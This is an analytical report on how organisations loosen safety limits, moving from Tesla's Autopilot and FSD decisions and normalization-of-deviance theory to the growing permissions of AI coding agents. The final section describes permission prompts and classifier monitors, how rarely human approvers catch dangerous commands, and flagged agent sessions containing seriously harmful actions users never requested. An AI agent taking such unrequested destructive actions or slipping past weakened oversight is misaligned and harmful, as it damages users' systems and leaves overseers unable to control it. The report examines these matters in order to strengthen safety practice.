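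Some engineers doubted that Tesla could deliver what Musk was promising at all, and his 2026 admission about Hardware 3 supports their doubts. In fairness, Tesla did warn on its website that the software still needed validation.

CNN reported in July 2017 that Musk dismissed some concerns as negligible compared with the lives Autopilot could save, and that employees struggled to see it that way. If Autopilot did save lives, that was a reason to release it soon, but it didn't justify a misleading name, since Tesla could have sold the same software as Copilot.

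### The demonstration video

Tesla promoted the 2016 announcement with a video of a Model X driving itself through city streets. The video opens with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Ashok Elluswamy, then director of Autopilot software, described how Tesla made the video in July 2022 testimony for a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California.

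Elluswamy testified that the video did not show what customers' cars could do at the time, according to a Reuters account published by Claims Journal in January 2023. Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and a car crashed into a fence while trying to park with nobody driving.

He defended the video as an attempt "to portray what was possible to build into the system". The Drive reported that Musk had told staff Tesla would present it in much the same way. The defence is unpersuasive because the caption doesn't mention that aim. Both the caption and Musk's tweet about the video describe the car's driving in the present tense. Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

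The testimony also makes the Times' other anonymous accounts more credible. The Times had reported the mapped route and the crash seven months before Elluswamy confirmed both under oath, and he still worked for Tesla and had no obvious reason to make the company look worse than it was. However, the sources who knew about the filming may not be the ones who described the meetings with Musk.

Elluswamy also testified that drivers could "fool the system" into registering them as attentive. He saw no safety problem with Autopilot as long as drivers paid attention, but the engineers who wanted eye tracking had doubted they would.

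### The radar dispute

Eight former Autopilot engineers told the Times that Musk's comparison of cameras to human eyes was deeply flawed. Some engineers had wanted to keep radar and add other sensors for bad weather and bright sunlight. Others backed Musk because radar data was hard to reconcile with camera data.

After the Williston crash, Tesla began developing its own radar, and in October 2016 it hired Duc Vu, a specialist from the parts maker Delphi, to work on it. Vu left 16 months later, other members of the radar team followed, and Tesla downgraded the project to research. When Musk announced in May 2021 that Tesla would stop putting radar in new cars, he said the company had tested how this would affect safety but gave no details.

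That October he wrote that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. In principle a second sensor shouldn't make an estimate worse, because the software can give a poor sensor very little weight. Suppose the camera and the radar each estimate the distance to the car ahead, with independent errors whose typical sizes are *c* and *r*. If the software weights each estimate according to its reliability, the typical error of the combination is:

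*cr* / √(*c*² + *r*²)

This is always smaller than both *c* and *r*. If the camera is typically wrong by 2 metres and the radar by 6, the combination is wrong by about 1.9 metres, slightly better than the camera alone. But if the software wrongly gives both equal weight, the error is √(*c*² + *r*²) / 2, or about 3.2 metres, which is much worse.

Radar helps only if the software gives its readings the right weight at each moment. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on neural networks, defended removing radar along these lines in a public talk in June 2021, showing a case in which radar kept losing track of a braking car that the cameras followed. His examples show that Tesla's combination of radar and cameras sometimes worked badly, but not how the cameras would perform in fog, which was the critics' concern.

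In March 2023 the Washington Post reported that the decision had appalled some engineers, and that they had asked a former executive how to talk Musk out of it. They did not succeed. NHTSA has asked Tesla about an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which may eventually show how strong the engineers' evidence was.

### What Tesla told California's regulator

In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, Insurance Journal reported. On 9 March officials at California's DMV asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, for an engineer's view of Musk's forecasts. Miguel Acosta, head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote in a memo, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." The transparency group PlainSite published the memo in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla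 engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021). Tesla told the DMV that Musk was extrapolating from how fast the software was improving.

Acosta recorded this as part of his job as a public official, so it is more reliable than an interview with someone who left on bad terms. But the wording is his, not Moore's, and Moore was speaking for Tesla. Calling the system Level 2 benefited Tesla because it kept the FSD Beta outside the state's testing rules, so Moore's answer was hardly dissent.

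Electrek concluded that Tesla was more careful with the regulator than Musk was in public. This reflects badly on Tesla because customers deciding whether to pay $10,000 for FSD heard Musk's forecast, not the engineers' assessment that Tesla gave the DMV.

### A test manager's lawsuit

The most recent complaint concerns the people who test FSD for Tesla. Javier Medrano managed a test fleet in Houston in 2024 and sued the company after it fired him. Campbell (2026) reported on the case in July in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*.

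Medrano says Tesla's own limit was 15 test drivers per manager and he had 38, according to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*. He was responsible for cars running around the clock in three shifts, and worked up to 80 hours a week. After one collision, he told HR that he could not remember the driver's call because he had answered it in his sleep. He says Tesla refused his requests for more staff, gave him an ultimatum about his performance and dismissed him in May 2025. He also alleges that Tesla trained its test drivers to wait until the last possible moment to take over, so that it could collect more data.

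Medrano wants his job back, lost pay and a stock award, so he has an interest in making the risks sound severe. But a court can check the limit of 15, the staffing records and the training material, which makes his claims easier to test than a former employee's memory of a meeting. The first pre-trial conference was scheduled for 19 November 2026.

### Who led the work

Four people who led Autopilot or its software left between December 2016 and mid-2019. In June 2017, *Tesla replaces chief of self-driving software* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) already described turmoil.

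| Leader | Role | Left | Reason given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Anderson | Ran the Autopilot programme | December 2016 | None about safety; he co-founded Aurora, a self-driving company |
| Chris Lattner | Ran Autopilot software from January 2017 | June 2017 | He and Tesla both called it a poor fit |
| Jim Keller | Ran Autopilot hardware from 2016, and software too from June 2017 | April 2018 | Return to chip design, at Intel |
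| Stuart Bowers | Ran Autopilot software from 2018 | 2019 | None |
| Andrej Karpathy | Led AI and computer vision from June 2017 | July 2022 | More time for technical work and teaching |
| Ashok Elluswamy | Ran Autopilot software from 2019 | Still in charge in late November 2026 | |

The leadership has been much steadier since 2019. Elluswamy joined as a software engineer in January 2014, before Autopilot existed as a product, and became vice president of AI software in late 2024, according to Teslarati. In June 2025 he also took over Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, when its chief engineer Milan Kovac left, according to Fortune.

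Other senior people have left since. David Lau, who had run Tesla's software for over a decade, left in 2025, and Raj Jegannathan, whose responsibilities had included AI infrastructure, left in February 2026. These exits came while deliveries were falling, according to Hull and Carlson (2026) in *Tesla IT executive Raj Jegannathan exits months after named to sales role*. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* that in August 2026 Shishuang Sun, a hardware director who had worked on Autopilot, joined a chip start-up founded by former colleagues.

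Few of these departures have a known connection to safety. The clearest case is Evan Nakano, an engineer below the top level, who wrote in a resignation letter quoted by the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that reckless decisions had potentially put customers' lives at risk. Ockerse left soon after Musk rejected his backup hardware, and Anderson resigned two months after the self-driving announcement. The timing suggests a link in both cases but doesn't prove one, and Anderson may simply have wanted to start a company. Vu, the radar specialist, left after a dispute about wiring, according to three former colleagues.

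### Who could delay a release

An engineer's report of a hazard makes a difference only if someone with the authority to delay the release is willing to do so. In most of these disputes, Musk had that authority, and he had also made the public promises. Anderson ran the programme but could not even change the name the marketing department used for it.

Some objections that failed inside Tesla succeeded later, when customers or regulators raised them. Tesla's engineers could only try to persuade Musk, while customers and regulators could reduce Tesla's sales or force a recall. In 2014 Musk disliked the look of the opening for the radar and ordered a rubber seal. Employees warned that the seal could trap snow and ice, but Tesla installed it without testing it in winter and fixed the problem only after customers complained that their radar had stopped working. Similarly, the objection about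 inattentive drivers succeeded only after NHTSA raised it, and the objection to the product's name succeeded only after regulators in California and Germany did.

Tesla sometimes held a feature back, as it did briefly with Navigate on Autopilot in 2018. Many more such cases may have gone unreported, because engineers have little reason to contact a reporter when the company acts on their concerns. The public accounts therefore can't show how often Tesla listened to its engineers. They do show that it overruled or ignored them on driver monitoring and on how it described the product, both of which later came up in crash investigations or lawsuits.

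Turnover makes it easier to remove a safeguard later, because the people who know why it exists may have gone. Suppose three people remember the reason for a limit, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all three have left after *t* years is:

(1 − 0.8^*t*)³

That is about 30% after five years and 58% after eight. The formula holds only if people leave independently. Members of a team often leave together, as Tesla's radar engineers did after Vu left, and then the knowledge can disappear within months. A newcomer who finds an annoying warning with no explanation can easily conclude that it serves no purpose.

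There is no public example of Tesla dropping a limit because everyone who understood it had left. Elluswamy's long service makes that less likely, although he now runs the robot programme as well. A written record of the reason and evidence for each limit would protect the limits better than one person's memory. It would also help Tesla answer NHTSA's question about why the company removed the chime from its poor-visibility alert.

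## Normalization of deviance: how a relaxed limit becomes the standard

An organisation can loosen its own safety limits without anybody deciding to take more risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance and described how it happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It could explain some of Tesla's relaxed limits even if nobody there overruled a safety objection for the sake of revenue.

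### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because the seals could fail in freezing weather. NASA launched anyway, and Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

The usual explanation was that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. According to a summary of the book by Psych Safety, a website about safety at work, Vaughan found that nobody had broken the rules or believed they were gambling. NASA had already been through the same steps many times:

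1. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They officially acknowledged the danger and reviewed the evidence.
3. They judged the risk acceptable, sometimes after a repair.
4. The shuttle flew and came back safely.
5. The damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case.

The repairs made the risk look manageable. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and NASA became convinced that the fixes worked because the shuttle kept returning safely.

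The fifth step is the dangerous one because small increases in risk compound. If a company accepts any change that makes its product at most 10% riskier than the previous version, no single change looks alarming, but after ten of them the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level.

Safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch, but by the rule of three, that record rules out only a risk above about one in eight per flight.

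Vaughan's chapter *System Effects* explains why the O-ring damage didn't alarm people more. NASA treated the shuttle as a working vehicle although it was still experimental, and many parts had anomalies on every mission. The O-ring damage was one of these anomalies, and so was the falling foam that later destroyed the shuttle Columbia. By the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data to do so.

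Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, trace a similar process at Boeing. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing first meant it for rare, steep climbs, then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor data led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The MCAS case is closer to driver assistance than the O-rings are, because Boeing expanded what the software could do while pilots remained responsible for correcting it.

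### Rasmussen's unseen boundary

The engineers Vaughan studied saw warning signs and explained them away, but the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen described how people can also drift into danger without any warning signs.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes work as a space with three boundaries: the organisation loses too much money beyond the first, staff have too much work beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, so both move away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. People continually try small variations in how they do their jobs, and they tend to keep those that save money or effort. They notice costs and workload every day, but they may not notice the safety boundary until they cross it.

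Backup defences make the boundary harder to see, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others still prevent an accident. Rasmussen argued that the defences therefore tend to decay when cost pressure dominates. He blamed this kind of drift for the Chernobyl disaster and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In the ferry's case, separate departments had made decisions about loading, passenger numbers and schedules without seeing their combined effect.

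Supervised driving has two main defences, the software and the driver. A driver who stops watching notices no difference as long as the software makes no serious mistake. If an update makes the software worse, attentive drivers may catch the extra errors and keep the crash rate almost unchanged. Either defence can weaken for a long time before both fail at once.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt and use them up. He thought safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise near it. Ford did the opposite when its manual left out the speed above which BlueCruise's cruise control ignored stopped vehicles.

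### Applying the theories to cars

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had a way to check on its test drivers but rarely used it, and the NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) argues that this culture normalized neglect of Uber's own safety protocol, and calls the Williston crash a similar case.

The comparison with Williston is only partly convincing. Uber neglected a procedure meant for its own staff. Tesla had put its road restriction in a manual for customers and had never enforced it, so it had no established practice to drift from.

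In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman, who disputed the FSD Beta's Level 2 label, told Congress that self-driving companies have "significant incentives" to cut corners on safety. This is close to Rasmussen's argument. But his criticism of Tesla's rolling stops doesn't fit Vaughan's theory. He told Courthouse News that it was a problem if a company "knowingly and intentionally" broke a basic traffic law and waited until it got caught, a kind of explanation Vaughan had rejected for Challenger.

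A large enough fine can deter a company that calculates what it can get away with, but it does less to change the behaviour of engineers who sincerely believe a practice is safe, so somebody outside their group has to check that belief.

### Confirmation, traffic rules and attention

Tesla set its own rule that drivers had to approve each lane change, then made approval optional in 2019 based on little evidence. In 2020 it relaxed its requirement that drivers confirm green lights, and by September 2026 a version of FSD could switch itself on in an emergency.

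Tesla had reportedly planned from the start to allow lane changes without driver confirmation. If so, requiring confirmation was a temporary precaution, and dropping it did not depart from Tesla's own standard, although the sequence looks like Vaughan's fifth step, with each release making the next seem smaller. Tesla can still fairly be criticized for testing that produced thin evidence, but that doesn't establish drift.

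Legislators set traffic rules, but Tesla's engineers programmed the rolling stops, and the company published no evidence beforehand that they were safe. The blog post *Tesla Rolling Stops* (2022) suggested instead that the driver tap the accelerator each time to skip the full stop. The driver, who could see the junction, would then have decided whether to break the law.

Speeding has lasted longer. In 2016 Tesla let Autosteer exceed the speed limit by 5 mph on undivided roads, and until November 2026 European drivers could set FSD to exceed it by 50%. Human drivers had normalized speeding long before, so a car that keeps to the limit can seem unusual. An end-to-end network can also learn to speed from human drivers without any engineer choosing it.

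Tesla told owners in 2015 to stay attentive and still does, so its written standard has hardly changed. But it has changed how inattentive a driver can be before the car gives a warning. Tesla tightened this limit in 2016 and 2023, then relaxed it for FSD. Musk had promised to relax it in proportion to improved safety, but Tesla never said how much improvement that required.

The stricter Autosteer checks from the 2023 recall also matter less now that new buyers in North America have to subscribe to FSD to get lane keeping. Vaughan's account fits attention better than it fits confirmation or traffic rules, because Tesla has kept the rule that drivers must pay attention while moving further from it in practice.

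### What drivers learn from uneventful trips

Drivers can go through the same steps on their own. Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving programme, so he knew the technology's limits better than most owners. Carscoops reports that months of uneventful trips made him comfortable using FSD away from highways. Then, on a residential street with his children in the car, the steering wheel jerked during a turn and the car hit a concrete wall, though everyone walked away.

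An individual driver learns very little from an uneventful record. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 5,000 trips, and a driver who has stopped watching makes two trips a day. That driver has an 86% chance of getting through a year without such an error. Among a million such drivers, about 136,000 would experience at least one that year.

An IIHS survey gives some idea of how many owners had become too trusting. The 604 participants, questioned between January and November 2021, all regularly used GM's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, according to *Many Americans treat driver assist systems like self-driving*. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

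With about 200 people in each group, sampling error is up to about plus or minus seven percentage points. The gap between ProPILOT and the other two is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot might be. The owners also differed in age and sex. Owners who feel comfortable don't necessarily look away, and a single survey can't show whether they had become more trusting over time.

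IIHS thought design and marketing had contributed. Advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. ProPILOT required hands on the wheel and let drivers adjust the steering without switching the system off, which may have kept them more involved.

The survey also contains evidence that customers would tolerate strict checks. Most people who had received attention reminders found them helpful, though some also found them annoying. After the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that being locked out of the system for ignoring warnings would make them feel safer. Tesla executives had reportedly worried that better monitoring would irritate drivers.

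### Very old drivers in Tesla's publicity

In September 2026 Musk shared a video of Larry, a 98-year-old from New Mexico who uses FSD to get around town. Larry says he trusts the car completely and doesn't "want to look at every intersection". Lambert (2026), in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*, reports that Musk added a heart emoji and that the clip passed 9 million views. Tesla states in its disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision".

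Larry said the car hadn't made mistakes and the odds were good. He was judging the risk by his own safe trips, much as NASA had judged the O-rings by safe flights.

*Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article published in November, examines a less clear-cut case. In July, Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego who uses FSD to visit her family and run errands. Musk has said that self-driving "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". The article discusses the video alongside Tesla's warning that FSD can't replace an attentive driver. It doesn't quote Lois as saying that she has stopped watching the road.

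Musk could be right about some of them. Osmonbekov cites University of Iowa research that found drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals, perhaps because of poorer vision or slower reactions. Those drivers may benefit from software that stops at red lights, but they may also be slow to step in when it doesn't. Even with imperfect supervision, FSD could make them safer if they would otherwise drive unaided, but it puts another poorly supervised car on the road if they would otherwise have given up driving. Tesla could help settle the question by publishing crash rates for each age group.

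Other owners still learn from the publicity what the company finds acceptable. Electrek notes that Tesla has also called FSD "your personal chauffeur", although people don't expect to supervise a chauffeur's driving.

### The case for calling it learning

A good engineer sets a cautious limit when little is known and relaxes it as evidence builds. If Tesla had never relaxed its limits, its cars would still brake for every green light. Rasmussen himself wrote that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that people then erode. Waymo expanded its driverless service while publishing far better evidence than Tesla has. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers had on the same roads. The figures are Waymo's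 own, but peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

Hindsight is another problem for Vaughan's theory. Researchers usually look for normalization after a disaster, when they know which warning mattered. No one investigates the organisations that were right to relax a limit. Barkett and colleagues, who write about AI companies, concede that the companies' record fits learning as well as it fits normalization.

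Tesla also tightened several limits. It added a dead man's switch to Summon, locked out drivers who ignored warnings, ended rolling stops and cut its speed margin in Europe. Regulators can act sooner than observers expect. On 13 January 2022, Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* called a recall over Tesla's "assertive mode" unlikely, and Tesla decided on one a week later. The blog post *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* objected to the recall, calling it "a very bad new power for NHTSA".

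These reversals are good evidence that Tesla could change course, but most followed outside pressure or a fatal crash, whereas Tesla usually relaxed limits on its own initiative.

A tightened limit can also miss the main problem. After the FSD recall of February 2023, IIHS said in *Tesla recall highlights more widespread issue with partial automation* that attentive drivers could have prevented the behaviour the recall covered. IIHS was more worried about misleading product names and weak safeguards for keeping drivers attentive.

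Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's limits change after new safety information, which would indicate learning, or after competitive events, which would indicate drift. This test is useful, but coincidences are common. A quarter ends every 13 weeks, so a release on a random date has about a 15% chance of falling within a week of a quarter's end. Better software and stronger competition also often arrive together.

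### Telling learning from drift

A relaxed limit is easier to judge if the company stated its criterion beforehand, let outsiders see the data, named someone who could refuse the change, and kept a working way to restore the old limit. The table applies these tests to three decisions.

| Test | Unconfirmed lane changes, US, 2019 | Fewer attention warnings in FSD, US, 2026 | Dutch approval of FSD, 2026 |
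|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion stated beforehand | None published | "Proportionate to improved safety", with no figure | European rules, with an exemption for new technology |
| Data open to outsiders | Total miles and lane changes | Crash rates that combine software and driver | Shared with other authorities, partly withheld from the public |
| Someone who could refuse | Nobody outside Tesla | Nobody outside Tesla | RDW, and each other country for its own roads |
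| Way back | Drivers could restore the confirmation | Tesla could send an update, but has stated no trigger | Approval ends if the EU formally rejects it |

A company has to choose the criterion for judging an update before collecting the data, because afterwards it can nearly always find a favourable one. If an update has no effect on safety and the company checks five independent measures, each with an even chance of looking better, at least one will look better 97% of the time. Tesla's comparison of honking, turn signals and hard braking for European regulators would be more persuasive if Tesla had committed to those measures before collecting the data. The criterion should also require comparing the new version with both the original standard and the latest one, because otherwise small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed.

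To check a result, outsiders need data on crashes, mileage by type of road and the number of times drivers stepped in to prevent a crash, but they don't need Tesla's source code. In slides on deployment, Koopman (2023) asks for a transparent, evidence-based safety argument and for outside stakeholders to help set the criteria. Companies can reasonably object that publishing some data would help competitors or identify customers, but an independent auditor could review that data without publishing it.

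The person who can refuse a release must not depend on it for a bonus or answer to the executive who promised it. Barkett and colleagues want the authority to halt a release kept separate from the authority to ship it, and they want safety objections answered in writing. Companies with good crash statistics still need these safeguards. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises Waymo for continuing to operate in Austin while its cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally, even though the school district had asked it to stop.

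Over-the-air updates make it technically easy to restore a limit, but customers will have got used to the looser version, and some may cancel if it is removed. A company is more likely to restore the limit if it has decided in advance what would trigger the reversal, such as a rise in late takeovers. Drivers' habits are harder to reverse than software. An update can make a Tesla give more warnings from one day to the next, but an owner who has spent six months reading messages at the wheel may take much longer to start watching the road again.

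## The growing permissions of AI agents

Programmers have also let software do more and more without their approval, and they have done so much faster than drivers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent as a model that directs its own work in a loop of planning, acting through software tools, observing the result and adjusting. Permissions are best documented for agents that write computer code.

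### How a coding agent asks permission

A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug on a payment page. The agent reads the relevant files, proposes an edit or a command, and waits for the programmer to approve or refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

Programmers can also turn off some or all of the agent's permission prompts. An allow-rule approves every command that matches a pattern, and some patterns are much broader than they look. If a rule permits any command that starts with "python", the agent can write and run any Python program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing everything. A setting called bypass removes the prompts altogether.

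| Arrangement | What the user does | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Accepts or ignores each suggested line of code | Nothing changes |
| Approval of each action | Approves each edit or command | The agent waits |
| Allow-rules | Approves a whole class of actions once | Actions in that class run, and the agent waits before others |
| Auto mode | Interrupts, or answers when the agent asks | Actions run unless an automated check blocks them |
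| Bypass | Interrupts | Every action runs |

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and is meant to block any that is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

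Agents also began to work for longer and in groups. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that many of the most advanced agents of the previous year had run as a single conversation, while some systems now combined several agents and worked for hours. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, so engineers find finished work in the morning.

A user can hardly approve each action at that scale. If five agents each propose a command every 30 seconds, the user has six seconds to read each one, even if they do nothing else.

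### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use these settings. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

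Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but their reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They were clearly following the work, but that doesn't mean they would have noticed a harmful command.

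The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect which users kept using the product. The study counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of agent turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust played a part. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

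Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar case, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anthropic's evidence includes an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate in tests without real consequences, so somebody would still have to check which tasks the agent had failed.

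### Does anyone read the prompts?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They may be careless, but careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every requested action were safe.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic is much better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

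These testers approved 86% of the unsafe proposals (*c* = 0.86 in the lane-change formula). Tesla published no such figure when it stopped requiring drivers to confirm lane changes. The best argument for Tesla's change was that people confirm out of habit, and the testers' approval rate is strong support for that argument in the case of coding agents.

The testers refused only six commands that auto mode's automated check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

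The testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing at stake. A programmer whose own customer database is at risk may read more carefully, but would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. A fairer objection is that Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for the experiment, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer, Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which suggests that auto mode is reasonably selective.

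Auto mode could still lead to more harm in total if agents do far more when nobody has to click to approve their commands. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and auto mode let through 116, so an agent in auto mode could issue almost eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in a product. That increase is far less than eightfold, but one pull request can involve any number of commands.

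Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, these users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the sessions.

The standard of comparison is a bigger problem. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This is realistic, but it judges the replacement against a check that has largely stopped working, much as NASA judged new O-ring damage against the damage it had already accepted. Another option is to ask people less often, about more important things. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of those rejections are probably about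 taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans.

### Reviewing the finished code

In most software companies, a colleague reviews a pull request before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

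The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The study's main estimate is that using AI caused a rise of about 1.5 times. Two other statistical methods gave average rises after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from no effect.

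The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, reviewers were commenting on about two-thirds more of them than before. But the number that no human reviewed had risen about ninefold.

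He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is mildly reassuring, but developers only undo faults they notice. Thinner review could leave more faults in place without increasing the share of changes undone, just as an inattentive Tesla driver doesn't take over from the system. The measures also miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

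This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The loss of review is easier to generalise, because any company that triples its code output without tripling its reviewers has to review a smaller share of the code or review it faster.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, defined by what the user still does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents inside companies, adopts these levels and cites SAE's driving levels as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation.

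| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs everything, and the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only monitor |

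Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that its capability doesn't determine that level. In their example, a user asks an agent with a fixed set of tools for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 1, the user decides what to search for and the agent summarises reports when asked. At Level 3, the same agent drafts the research plan, does the reading and asks the user which questions to pursue.

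Unlike SAE's driving levels, the agent levels rise when an agent no longer needs approval for an action. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy on this scale, however capable it is, while auto mode comes closest to Level 4. Anthropic therefore raised the level for many users by changing a default setting.

The scale is less useful for judging whether approval works. All 1,053 testers could refuse a dangerous command, but most didn't.

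Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to describe how an agent behaves. A developer that raised the default autonomy level would presumably need a new certificate, so it could not make the change without an outside decision. But users can change the level in the settings, so a certificate that didn't cover the most permissive setting would be a poor guide to how people actually use the agent.

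*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, so developers should not build agents that need no human control at all. This is a good reason to keep some human control, but it is less help against the gradual expansion of agents' permissions. Auto mode still stops for some actions and users can still interrupt it, so a company could accept this argument and keep removing approvals for years.

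### How closely this resembles driving

Tesla in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 both replaced the user's approval of an action with a chance to stop it. Anthropic substituted a tested automated classifier for the approval, while Tesla offered a notification and a check for hands on the wheel. But a Tesla driver had a moment to cancel a lane change, whereas a command that deletes files may finish before anyone can read it, so for fast actions the classifier is effectively the only safeguard.

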